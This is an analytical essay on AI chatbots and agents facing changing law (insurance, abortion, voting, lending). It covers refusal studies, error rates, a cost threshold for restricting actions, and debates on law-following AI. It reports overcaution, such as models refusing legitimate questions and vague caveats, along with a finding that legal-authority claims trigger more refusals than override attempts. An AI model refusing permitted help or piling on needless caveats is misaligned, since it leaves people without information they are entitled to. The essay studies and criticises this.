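> No. Federal regulations prohibit health plans from categorically excluding gender-transition care (45 CFR 92.207(b)(4)). Laws in this area may change, so I suggest consulting a qualified attorney.

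The provision is real, but a court voided it in October 2025. The warning doesn't repair the mistake, because laws in every area may change and the reader gets no reason to doubt this one in particular. A better reply would be:

> As of December 5, 2026, no federal regulation specifically forbids this exclusion, but it could still be illegal under a federal statute or Washington State law. The federal health department banned such exclusions in 2024, and a court voided the ban in October 2025. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still prohibits sex discrimination by most health insurers, but courts disagree about whether a blanket exclusion counts. In 2025 a federal court in Washington ruled against an insurer that excluded one of these treatments for transgender minors, but other recent decisions have made such cases harder to win. Washington law may require your plan to cover the care,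 though state insurance law mostly doesn't apply if your employer pays claims itself instead of buying insurance. Do you know which kind of plan you have? Your HR department can tell you. Your plan booklet is also worth checking, because the plan may cover the treatment even if no law requires it.

The better reply leaves out *Bostock*, *Skrmetti* and most of the ten changes since 2016 because the reader can't do much with them. A lawyer asking the same question would need them all. An insurer's own chatbot could give a shorter reply, since it already has the booklet and information on who funds the plan.

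Taranukhin and Shwartz would grade such a reply by whether it answers, narrows the claim, asks a question, warns, corrects a false premise or declines. One reply can do several of these. For high-risk questions, they would give no credit on this part of the grade to an answer that states an unsupported deadline or eligibility rule as settled law. They would also limit the credit for an answer that refuses everything when a narrower answer was possible. They tested their labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves to six questions, which shows that people can apply the labels but doesn't measure how often real chatbots fail.

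In that trial, blanket refusals avoided unsupported claims but left out procedural information the system could safely have given. This omission matters most for people who can't afford a lawyer. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which found that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems.

### How often chatbots refuse

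Current models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended questions in each of nine languages and counted an answer as a refusal only if it gave no substantive information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent of the time, or about two answers in 3,600, and Gemini-3-Flash never refused. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 0.44 percent of the time, mostly in Swahili and Zulu. Because these were general medical questions, the results could fail to reflect refusals about legally contested care.

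Studies of more sensitive topics have found higher rates, but mainly in small or older models. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) asked models to fill in a survey about abortion while playing women of different backgrounds. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused for 8 to 10 percent of the 627 characters, sometimes replying that it couldn't "create content that promotes or condones abortion." No other model refused. Llama's refusal rate varied widely by race, from 8.1 percent for White characters to 75 percent for those whose race was "Other".

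*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* found that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 3 of 21 medical prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and none of the 17 that didn't. With so few prompts, chance alone would put all three refusals in the first group about one time in six. The study is better evidence about the quality of answers than about refusals. Even the best model's answers were appropriate only a little over half the time, whether or not the prompt mentioned an identity.

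Mentioning the law can make a model refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) added a polite claim of legal authority to the start of prompts for four small models that an organization can run on its own computers. Llama, Gemma and Apertus refused significantly more often, while Qwen 3 almost never refused either way. For Gemma and Apertus, the claim led to more refusals than an explicit attempt to override the model's safety training. A clinic that describes its legal duties in the system prompt should therefore check whether the model now refuses routine questions.

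Some refusals come from a company's refusal policy (the rules for which requests a system declines, answers in part or answers in full) and may have little to do with the law where the user lives. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* summarizes a Mother Jones report that Meta blocked its chatbot from discussing abortion with minors, and that the policy may also have affected adults. Meta disputes the claims.

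A related problem is refusing because of another country's politics or laws. A Meta Oversight Board study, covered in AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), found that major AI systems are more likely to refuse to criticize restrictive governments. Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing President Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticizing Thailand's king or China's leader. A model that refuses because Thai law forbids insulting the king may be applying that law to a user in Ohio who isn't bound by it.

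### How often their answers are wrong

Wrong and incomplete answers seem to be a bigger problem than refusals. In *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash six questions about abortion law in Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Of 108 long answers, 34 percent were incorrect and 45 percent left out relevant law. The models did worst on New Jersey, the state with the fewest restrictions. ChatGPT invented a mandatory 24-hour waiting period there, which could have led a patient to delay an appointment for no reason.

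The pilot was small and both models are now old, so its ranking of the states is unreliable. By its strictest measure, only 19 percent of the repeated questions got consistent answers. That slightly overstates the inconsistency, because Encarnación and Metaxa counted answers as inconsistent if they cited different sources, even when the content was similar.

Evidence about how chatbots' answers change with a user's stated location is mostly anecdotal. An advocate named Nall said in a Salon article (2026) that chatbots had recommended crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to people in restrictive states. Nall also said that advocates were rewriting their websites because search rankings influence chatbots' answers. Opposing groups can do the same, so a chatbot's account of disputed law may partly reflect which side is better at search-engine optimization. The watchdog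 group Campaign for Accountability reported in *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical "Abortion Pill Reversal"* (2025) that five chatbots had given women the phone number of an anti-abortion hotline. The hotline promotes a treatment that the group calls unproven and potentially dangerous.

Voting rules are usually less disputed than abortion law, but they also vary by state and change often. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions. It found that the systems had improved, but that their answers were often incomplete and inconsistent, and that they directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. Referring voters to the state's website is one of the easiest ways to protect them from an outdated answer, because the site should have the current deadline even if the model doesn't. CyberScoop likewise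 reported that AI systems had become better at basic facts but weren't reliable enough to be a voter's main source.

In May 2026, the company Forum AI published a broader test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The test covered news, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots err on questions such as when to register to vote.

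The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found a more reassuring result. Around one in eight British voters used chatbots for information at the time of the 2024 election, and there was little evidence that this made people less informed. This is compatible with the American results, since people can learn more about politics from a chatbot on average while a few of them miss a registration deadline because of it. Those few matter a great deal for legal questions, because someone who misses a deadline can lose the chance to vote or appeal.

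### Do caveats make answers useless?

Critics of cautious chatbots argue that constant caveats leave people with nothing they can act on. A good example comes from early December 2025, when Mashable found that ChatGPT briefly described getting abortion pills by mail in Texas as "risky," "uncertain" and full of "unsettled" questions, and didn't give more detail at first. Mashable couldn't establish why, but ChatGPT may have begun to give more weight to coverage of a new Texas law, HB 7, than to other states' laws protecting the doctors who send the pills.

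The law was unsettled, so "uncertain" was accurate. But the user needed to know whether the uncertainty was about Texas's ability to enforce HB 7 against people in other states or about whether the patient personally faced any penalty. *Skip the AI*, by If/When/How, which runs a free legal helpline on reproductive rights, warns that bad information can delay care or increase legal risk. A vague warning can also delay care, by leading a reader to assume the worst about both questions.

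The remedy is to keep only the caveats that could change what the reader does. "State law probably doesn't apply if your employer pays the claims itself" is worth including because the reader can find out who pays them, whereas "Laws vary by state" rarely affects what the reader does. A chatbot could take such caveats from the status records described earlier and add one only when the record for the relevant provision reads "stayed" or "disputed".

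Developers also have to be careful about how they grade answers. *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (2024) asked people to select the states in which an AI answer was correct. One sample answer began "Yes, abortion is still legal in the United States", which was true in only some states. But it told people to select every state if the answer merely explained that the law varies by location. This rule suits a study of whether answers favor some groups over others, but if developers used it to train a model, the model could get full marks without ever telling anyone what the law is.

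### A rule for helping and acting

When a system has to help or act, a developer can compare the expected cost of going ahead with the expected cost of holding back. The system should restrict what it does when

p × V > (1 − p) × R

Here p is the chance that the restrictive requirement binds, V is the loss from violating it if it does, and R is the loss from restricting needlessly if it doesn't. Rearranging gives a threshold of R ÷ (V + R), and restricting is the better choice when p is above it.

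Suppose an employer's AI agent is about to delete old data from its hiring software. The employer's lawyers aren't sure whether California's four-year retention rule covers applicants who would have worked remotely from California for an office in Nevada. Nobody can restore the data later, and the employer might need it in a lawsuit, so V is 10. Storage is cheap, so R is 1. The threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 percent, so the agent should keep the data even if the lawyers think the rule probably doesn't apply.

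Suppose a state requires insurers to collect an extra form before paying for a treatment, and a court may have suspended the requirement. If the insurer's software pays without the form and the requirement was in force, the insurer owes a small fine and can collect the form afterward, so V is 1. If the software holds the payment needlessly, a patient may have to interrupt treatment, so R is 4. The threshold is 4 ÷ 5, so the software should hold the payment only if the requirement is more than 80 percent likely to be in force.

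| Chance that the requirement binds | Deleting hiring data (V = 10, R = 1) | Paying without the form (V = 1, R = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Delete | Pay |
| 20% | Keep the data | Pay |
| 50% | Keep the data | Pay |
| 90% | Keep the data | Hold the payment |

At either 20 or 50 percent, the same amount of legal doubt leads to opposite decisions in different cases. The table also shows that p often doesn't have to be precise. Even if the employer's lawyers disagree about whether the chance is 20 or 90 percent, the agent should keep the data.

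For an explanation, V is usually close to zero, so the threshold is close to 100 percent and the system should nearly always answer. V is often lower when the system helps a person who will make the final decision than when it acts alone, because the person might notice a problem or decide not to go ahead.

The formula doesn't allow a system to break a law that it knows applies. If a requirement certainly binds, p is 1, the right side of the formula is zero, and the system always restricts. But with a high enough R, the formula would allow the system to go ahead even when the requirement is 95 percent likely to bind. One could still object that this lets a company disregard a law that probably applies whenever obeying it is expensive enough. A developer can prevent this by setting a ceiling, so that the system restricts whenever p is above 90 percent, for example, whatever the costs. Kolt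 and colleagues write that a system's designers have to choose the level of assurance that it will comply with the law, and a ceiling would be one way to make that choice.

### Where the formula fails

The formula adds up harms to different people. In the payment example, the insurer pays any fine and the patient goes without treatment. The insurer also chooses the numbers, so it has an incentive to make V large and R small. Needless restrictions can also fall mostly on one group, as Llama's refusals did, and an average R would hide this. A company should at least record who bears each harm and have a representative of patients or applicants review the numbers.

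Lawyers may also disagree so much about p that no single estimate is credible. A clear example is HB 7, a Texas law that targets out-of-state makers and providers of abortion pills, while New York and 22 other states have shield laws, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Texas's attorney general had already sued a New York doctor whom he accused of mailing pills to Texas. Seago, a supporter of HB 7, considers the shield laws unconstitutional, while Democratic legislators say parts of HB 7 are unconstitutional.

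If a New York clinic's AI system prepares a prescription for a patient in Texas, p may be high in a Texas court and low in a New York one. The clinic should estimate a separate range for each place where somebody could sue, because an average wouldn't be accurate for either court. If every range is on the same side of the threshold, the system can proceed or hold back accordingly. Otherwise, the doctor and the clinic's lawyers should decide.

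A mistaken p does more harm when a system applies it to many claims. If the system pays 10,000 claims without the form, the errors won't average out, because the requirement either binds for all of the claims or for none of them. The insurer should therefore estimate V and R for the whole batch, including the possibility that small fines add up to a large one or that thousands of patients wait at once.

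The formula also leaves out cases where holding back is illegal because a law requires action, as with the federal deadline for urgent claims. A developer can cover these cases by adding q × D to the right side, where q is the chance that a duty to act binds and D is the loss from breaching it. With p at 20 percent, V at 10 and R at 1, going ahead has an expected loss of 2 and holding back 0.8, so the system should hold back. If holding back also has a 50 percent chance of breaching a duty, with a loss of 6, its expected loss rises to 3.8 and the system should go ahead.

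### Asking, escalating and taking reversible steps

Many close cases become easier with one more fact. As with a user's location, the system should ask only if the answer could move p across the threshold. If the employer in the data example can tell the agent that none of its applicants lived in California, the agent can delete the data. The system shouldn't ask for facts it already has. The person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs has already named the other party, so the chatbot should give the 60-day deadline without another question.

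Sometimes the system can find a step that is safe on either reading. If someone has lost a federal civil case and doesn't say who the other party was, the chatbot can explain both deadlines and advise planning for the shorter one, because an appeal filed within 30 days is on time whether or not the government is a party. An employer unsure whether Illinois law covers an applicant can send the required notice anyway.

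If no step is safe on both readings, the system should pass the decision to a person when the stakes are high, the estimates of p fall on both sides of the threshold, and somebody can respond in time. That person needs the authority to decide, along with the facts, the disputed provision, the latest court order and the deadline. Sending a message to an inbox that nobody reads has the same effect as refusing. A chatbot that serves the public may escalate by referring the caller to a state insurance office or a legal helpline. The referral works better if the chatbot first explains what it can, so that the caller knows what to ask.

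While the system waits for an answer, it should prefer reversible steps, such as saving a draft instead of sending it or archiving data instead of deleting it. With health claims, though, a step the insurer can undo may not be reversible for the patient. An insurer can easily reverse a denial, but a patient who has already missed a month of treatment can't get that month back. Paying the claim while the legal question is open may be the more reversible choice, since the insurer can often correct the paperwork or recover the money later.

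## Whether AI behavior should follow every reversal

Paying a claim while a legal question is open resolves only that claim. Once a court rules, the insurer has to decide whether to change its system for every member, and whether to change it back if a higher court or a new administration reverses the rule. The system could follow every change in the law, keep certain protections regardless of the current rule, or do what the company deploying it chooses within legal limits.

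### Following the law through every change

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for following the law. This law review article is about agents that can do anything a human expert can do on a computer. It argues that these agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It warns against "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do the user more harm than good.

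The argument that AI behavior should follow every reversal depends on accepting that law has more public legitimacy than a company's own values, that it changes through accountable procedures, and that an AI system should obey it even when it changes for the worse.

The claim about legitimacy concerns who sets the limits for a model that refuses some requests. If the developer does, a small group of employees decides for everybody. *Law-Following AI* acknowledges that law's legitimacy is imperfect, but says that in a republic law has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". A federal bill has to pass two chambers with different electorates, and courts can strike down the resulting law. Law also has recognized texts and a way to settle disputes about their meaning, both of which ethics lacks.

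The argument from legitimacy fits statutes much better than it fits the recent reversals. Congress left Section 1557 unchanged throughout, and HHS and individual judges made all ten changes in its status. A defender of the argument can reply that Congress gave HHS its power, that HHS has to answer public comments before it issues a rule, and that courts review the result. A company can edit a model specification without meeting any such requirements. This reply is stronger for regulations than for guidance, which skips public comment. Legitimacy therefore gives a developer a good reason to follow final regulations and binding judgments, and a weaker reason to follow an agency's notification.

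Kolt and colleagues write that the target of legal alignment changes "automatically" as lawmakers amend the law and courts interpret it. A developer therefore doesn't need its own committee on what health plans should cover. But the model doesn't update automatically. Kolt and colleagues concede that it is technically challenging to build systems that can absorb frequent and substantial changes, and that developers will have to keep updating both the legal materials and the tests. A system that lagged six months behind the law would have been out of date on the health care rules for 39 percent of the past decade.

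*Law-Following AI* offers a partial answer. Agents would look up current statutes and cases, track changes, and consult lawyers in hard cases, rather than follow a fixed list of rules learned in training. A company could then handle legal changes in the parts of the system it can update quickly. This approach still depends on a good record of court orders, which the printed regulations don't provide.

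The claim about obeying worse laws is the hardest to defend. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. They are less sure about a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it. *Law-Following AI* warns that agents that rigorously obey an autocracy's laws could help it by monitoring and reporting dissidents. Some lawbreaking, such as civil disobedience, has also helped good legal systems improve. An AI system that never resisted a law or contested a settled interpretation of one would remove that source of improvement.

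Defenders reply that an AI system that follows only the laws it likes is dangerous too, since the fairness of law depends largely on applying it equally. Kolt and colleagues suggest using international human rights as a check on domestic law. That is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the claim that AI should follow every change.

Most reversals don't raise this problem, because they lift a prohibition without requiring anyone to do what it had prohibited. After the October 2025 vacatur, for example, an insurer's software could keep approving the same claims. A system that follows every change in the law therefore has to change what it tells people much more often than what it does.

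A further difficulty is that a single district judge could change the law for every AI agent at once. *Law-Following AI* discusses this possibility and suggests sending such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Something close to this could have happened in 2025. On the traditional view, Guirola's vacatur removed the provisions for everybody, but his reading of Section 1557 doesn't bind a judge in Oregon. If every model had immediately adopted that reading, a district court's opinion would have had more influence than the legal system gives it. A model can avoid this by treating the order as binding and describing the reasoning as one court's view.

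A workshop report by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, raises a similar concern about enforcement. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and automatic compliance could give force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly. *Law-Following AI* itself proposes much less than perfect obedience. It gives priority to core criminal, constitutional and tort law, would let agents take some legal risks, and makes its strongest case for agents that exercise government power. Those core laws rarely reverse, so the article gives only limited support for following every reversal of a rule on insurance benefits.

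### Keeping a floor under the law

A developer could instead commit its models to a fixed minimum of human rights, rules of professional ethics and safety measures, whatever the current law is. This works only if people can agree on what the minimum includes, the law allows it, and a private company is entitled to set it.

People can agree on a principle's wording but disagree about what it means. OpenAI says it won't allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Someone could argue that a health plan that refuses all transition-related care is scaled exclusion. OpenAI probably didn't have insurance in mind, since the phrase appears in a list with manipulation and the erosion of civic participation, but the text doesn't rule out that reading. Similarly, supporters and opponents of each HHS rule say they are protecting patients, so a commitment to "protect patients" wouldn't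 settle their disagreement.

The best response is to keep the minimum standards narrow and define them in terms of conduct. For example, a developer could commit its model never to invent a medical reason for a denial, never to tell a patient that the law forbids a treatment when the hospital has simply chosen not to offer it, and never to interrupt urgent care without alerting a clinician. People on both sides of the dispute over transition-related care could accept all of these commitments, which leave lawmakers and courts to decide whether plans should cover the care.

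Whether the law leaves room for a floor depends on the type of change, and the CFPB's April 2026 lending rule contains both types. It removed the effects test, so under that rule a credit card lender no longer has to worry about unintended disparities between groups. Suppose a developer had committed to having its model point out unexplained gaps in approval rates and suggest equally accurate alternatives. This change permits less protection but doesn't forbid more, so the developer can keep the commitment. Some lenders will object that the warnings take up their time and create evidence for a lawsuit. Those burdens are real, but they come from the developer's choice and don't put it in conflict with the rule.

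The same rule bars for-profit lenders from basing special purpose credit programs on traits such as race or sex. In a 2020 advisory opinion, the bureau had told lenders that they could require participants to share such a trait. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Special Purpose Credit Programs; Rescission* (2026) withdrew that opinion because it conflicted with the new rule. If a developer had relied on the opinion and committed its model to supporting loan programs for Black business owners, a bank's AI agent could now break federal law by keeping that commitment.

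In this case, the agent's actions, at least, have to follow the changed law rather than the floor. The model can still explain the change, help the bank challenge it in court, or help design a program based on income, as long as income isn't a disguised substitute for race. A defender of the floor could say that the commitment was a mistake from the start because it made one side's position in a policy dispute permanent. A commitment to help people find credit they qualify for could have stayed in place after the change.

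Redrafting won't solve every conflict. If a government orders a company to use its model to identify dissidents, the company can only comply, refuse and accept the penalty, or leave the country. But minimum standards that consist of refusals are generally easier to keep than ones that promise services. A government can end a loan program with one sentence in a regulation, but it rarely orders a particular company's model to perform a particular act.

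Even when the law leaves developers room to choose how their AI behaves, the objection to private policymaking remains. Voters can't remove a developer's policy team the way they can remove a president who changes a rule on insurance. OpenAI raises the objection about itself, writing that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good. *Law-Following AI* describes how Google's Gemini in 2024 refused to draw a "white couple" but drew couples of other races. Critics concluded that the company's employees had built their politics into the model.

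Having no floor doesn't avoid the problem, because helping with everything legal is also a choice about what the model should do. A company can make its choice easier to defend by keeping the floor short, publishing it, and borrowing from documents others wrote, such as human rights treaties. This approach justifies only a few commitments. A company's commitments may not be stable either. OpenAI reworded its rule on law twice in less than eighteen months.

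### Letting the deployer choose

Many companies would prefer to decide for themselves whether their AI systems follow each reversal. OpenAI already leaves much to them by dividing its specification into a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults that a developer or user can override. The argument for letting deployers choose is that they bear the liability, know the setting, and have to stay within the law.

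Liability is a strong incentive in some places and a weak one in others. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), as printed by FindLaw, punitive damages in a class action can't exceed $500,000 or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For a bank worth $10 billion, the cap is $500,000, or 0.005 percent of its net worth. The bank would also owe actual damages, which the act doesn't cap, but applicants may have trouble proving how much a refused loan cost them. Insurance can also weaken the incentive. O'Keefe and colleagues note in the workshop report that insurers don't seem to have made companies much better at cybersecurity.

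Government agencies face even less risk of liability. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner can't sue it under the main federal civil rights statute, because it isn't a "person", and the state may be immune. The article proposes requiring tests of such agents before an agency may deploy them. The argument from liability is stronger for private hospitals and insurers, because they also face regulators, licensing boards and patients who can go elsewhere.

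The argument from local knowledge is stronger. For example, a chain with hospitals in Tennessee, Massachusetts and Illinois might use one AI system for several jobs.

| Task | Tennessee | Massachusetts | Illinois | Sensible setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare a puberty-blocker prescription for a 15-year-old with gender dysphoria | State law forbids it | No state ban | No state ban | Different by state |
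| Tell job applicants that AI will screen them | Optional | Optional | State law requires it | Notify everyone |
| Estimate kidney function | Federal rule leaves the formula open but requires efforts against discrimination | Same | Same | One formula everywhere |

The chain knows where each patient is, which jobs are in Illinois and which formula its laboratories use. The developer knows none of this, so it would make worse choices than the chain. A single national setting would suit the applicant notice and the kidney formula, but not the prescription.

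The chain could also decide that maintaining two settings is too much trouble and stop offering the treatment to minors everywhere. Patients in Boston would then lose care that Massachusetts doesn't ban, unless the state's discrimination law prevented it. Hospitals have always decided which services to offer, as a defender of deployer choice can point out, but software makes it easier to apply such a decision to every hospital in one afternoon, and to hide it. If a patient in Boston asks about the treatment, the chatbot should say that the hospital doesn't offer it, not that the law forbids it, even if the chain would find the second answer more convenient. So if deployers are allowed to choose, the developer should enforce at least a minimal requirement that the chatbot tell people the truth.

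It also works poorly when the legal limits are in dispute, because a company can choose the reading that saves it the most money. The chain should at least record which reading it adopted and why, so a regulator or court can review the decision.

### Laws that change too often

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, described eight ways to fail at making law. One is to change the rules so often that people can't use them to plan. In his parable, a king called Rex amends a new code daily until an angry pamphlet appears with the line "A law that changes every day is worse than no law", as quoted in INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*, an Indian university course text.

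This is a weak reason for a developer to ignore a rule that keeps reversing. Ten changes in nine years is far from one a day, and for most of that time an insurer could find out what HHS required. *Law and Social Order in Lon L. Fuller and F. A. Hayek* (Warner, 1986) also argues that Fuller's principles are a morality of legislation. On that reading, they tell lawmakers how to do their job, and a software company doesn't gain the authority to replace lawmakers' rules with its own when they do it badly.

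Fuller's point matters more for the people who use AI systems than for the systems themselves. A chatbot that looks up the law each morning could keep up even with King Rex's changes. But a patient who books surgery four months ahead, or an employer that sets its health benefits once a year, can't plan around an answer that changes every week, even if it is right every time. A helpful chatbot would therefore tell them how long an answer is likely to last, for example by mentioning that an appeal is pending or that the plan's terms are fixed until December 31.

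Automation could make the problem worse. Retraining staff and rewriting forms is slow and expensive, which gives agencies a reason not to change rules too often. If companies could comply overnight by updating a database, agencies might change rules more freely, and patients would bear more of the disruption.

### Changing the law to change the models

If widely used models follow the law automatically, governments gain a new way to influence what people hear. For example, if every health chatbot had treated HHS's 2021 notification on gender identity as binding law, one official could have withdrawn it without public comment and changed the answers given to millions of patients.

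The problem is harder for agents that work for the government. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that officials should verify that such agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. But the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes refuse to follow those interpretations. Agents that always accept the president's reading offer little protection against a president who breaks the law, but if they can reject it, software can override the judgment of an elected official.

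Purchasing terms, such as those under the federal order on AI neutrality, can have a similar effect, because maintaining a separate version of a model for the government costs money. A developer might decide to sell everybody the government's version, and the next administration could then write terms that push the model's answers the other way.

Some of this influence is legitimate. Lawmakers pass laws to change behavior, and a government may decide what it buys. A public rule that changes how banks' AI systems handle loans is ordinary regulation. The worry is most serious when a change skips public procedure or affects how a model describes facts to people outside the government. Developers can reduce the risk by having models report guidance as guidance, keeping contract terms out of their public products, and publishing the instructions they add.

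### Devices that soften a change

Lawmakers have long had ways to give people time to adjust to a new rule or to protect those who relied on the old one. Some of these methods already have counterparts in AI development.

| Device | In law | In AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed effective date | Exists for most new regulations | Exists in ordinary software that can switch on a set date; only an idea for trained behavior |
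| Good-faith reliance defense | Exists in some statutes | Only an idea |
| Waiting for a final judgment | Exists in part, since courts can put orders on hold during an appeal | Only an idea |
| Versioned text with a public change log | Exists for federal regulations | Exists at OpenAI |
| Expiry date | Exists in "sunset" clauses, which end a law unless legislators renew it | Only an idea |

Delayed effective dates work well when nothing else happens in the meantime. The CFPB issued its lending rule on April 22, 2026, and Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* gave July 21 as the effective date, which left lenders 90 days to prepare. The first lawsuit came 35 days after the rule was issued. In its complaint, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) called the rule "a drastic turn, without justification". A court could have blocked the rule before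 July 21, so a careful bank would have prepared its new settings but kept them off until then.

Related documents can also take effect on different days. On June 17, the CFPB withdrew its advisory opinion on special purpose credit programs, 34 days before the new rule took effect. Until then, the old regulation still allowed the programs, although the guidance on how to set one up was gone. An AI system that treated the withdrawal as a ban would have applied the change too early.

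Reliance defenses cover past conduct. Under ECOA, a lender isn't liable for what it did in good faith "in conformity with any official rule, regulation, or interpretation" of the CFPB, according to the text on FindLaw. This holds even if the bureau later rescinds the rule or a court finds it invalid. According to the CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B, following the commentary gives a lender the same protection.

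Suppose a card issuer stops checking for disparate impact in August 2026 and a court strikes down the new rule in 2028. Applicants generally have five years to sue, but the issuer could use the defense for decisions it made between those dates. That is fair to the issuer, which did what the government said was lawful, but hard on a rejected applicant, who may get no damages for treatment a court has since found illegal.

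The defense covers only liability under ECOA, so it doesn't help against a claim under state law or the Fair Housing Act. It protects a lender that acted before a rule changed, but not a bank whose model is still applying a rule a month after the CFPB rescinded it. A chatbot's mistaken summary of the law wouldn't qualify for the defense either, because it isn't an official interpretation.

Protection varies under other laws. The U.S. Code has a similar defense for electronic money transfers, and it also excuses unintentional errors by companies with procedures "reasonably adapted to avoid any such error". The excuse for errors might help a bank whose software loaded an old rule despite good checks, but it might not help one that misread the new rule, because the Supreme Court held in 2010 that a comparable defense in debt collection law doesn't cover mistakes about what that law means. Title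 VII protects employers that rely on the EEOC's formal written interpretations, which probably don't include its internal memo on closing disparate-impact charges. Section 1557 has no such clause, so an insurer that adopted a blanket exclusion after the 2025 vacatur could still lose a lawsuit under the statute.

An agency must consider people's reliance on an old rule, which gives companies an argument for keeping the rule but doesn't guarantee that the agency will keep it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer law group NCLC, quotes the bureau's conclusion that matching the statute's wording was "paramount".

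A developer should wait for a final judgment before training a ruling into its model, but an insurer using that model should add a new order to the prompt or database at once. A developer that had trained in the 2022 ruling against HHS's notification would have had to train it out again after the appeal. But if an insurer's chatbot had ignored the July 2024 injunction and stay until the judgment was final and the time to appeal had passed, it would have misdescribed the law for more than 17 months.

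AI developers have gone furthest with public change logs. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec as open source, and says that publishing rules constrains change by forcing it to be explicit. It wants to be able to revise the document without making it "an unstable moving target". Anyone can compare two versions, but a log is only useful if it mentions the changes that matter, and OpenAI's February 2025 announcement didn't mention that it had narrowed its rule on law. An entry for a change based on law should name the statute, rule or judgment behind it. Kolt and colleagues would go further by giving outsiders a right to see the specifications and system prompts that companies actually use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. A patient group could then check whether an insurer's chatbot still relied on a void rule.

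An expiry date would force someone to recheck a rule that a developer or deployer has copied from the law. If each record expired after 90 days, a change in the law could go unnoticed for at most 90 days, and for about 45 on average if changes came at random. HHS took 223 days to give official notice of the 2025 judgment. A large company could manage the work, since reviewing 400 records four times a year at 15 minutes each takes 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time.

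If the software deletes expired records, a valid protection could disappear while the person responsible for it is on vacation. When a record expires, the system should instead look up the current law and pass the question to a person if it can't find a clear answer.
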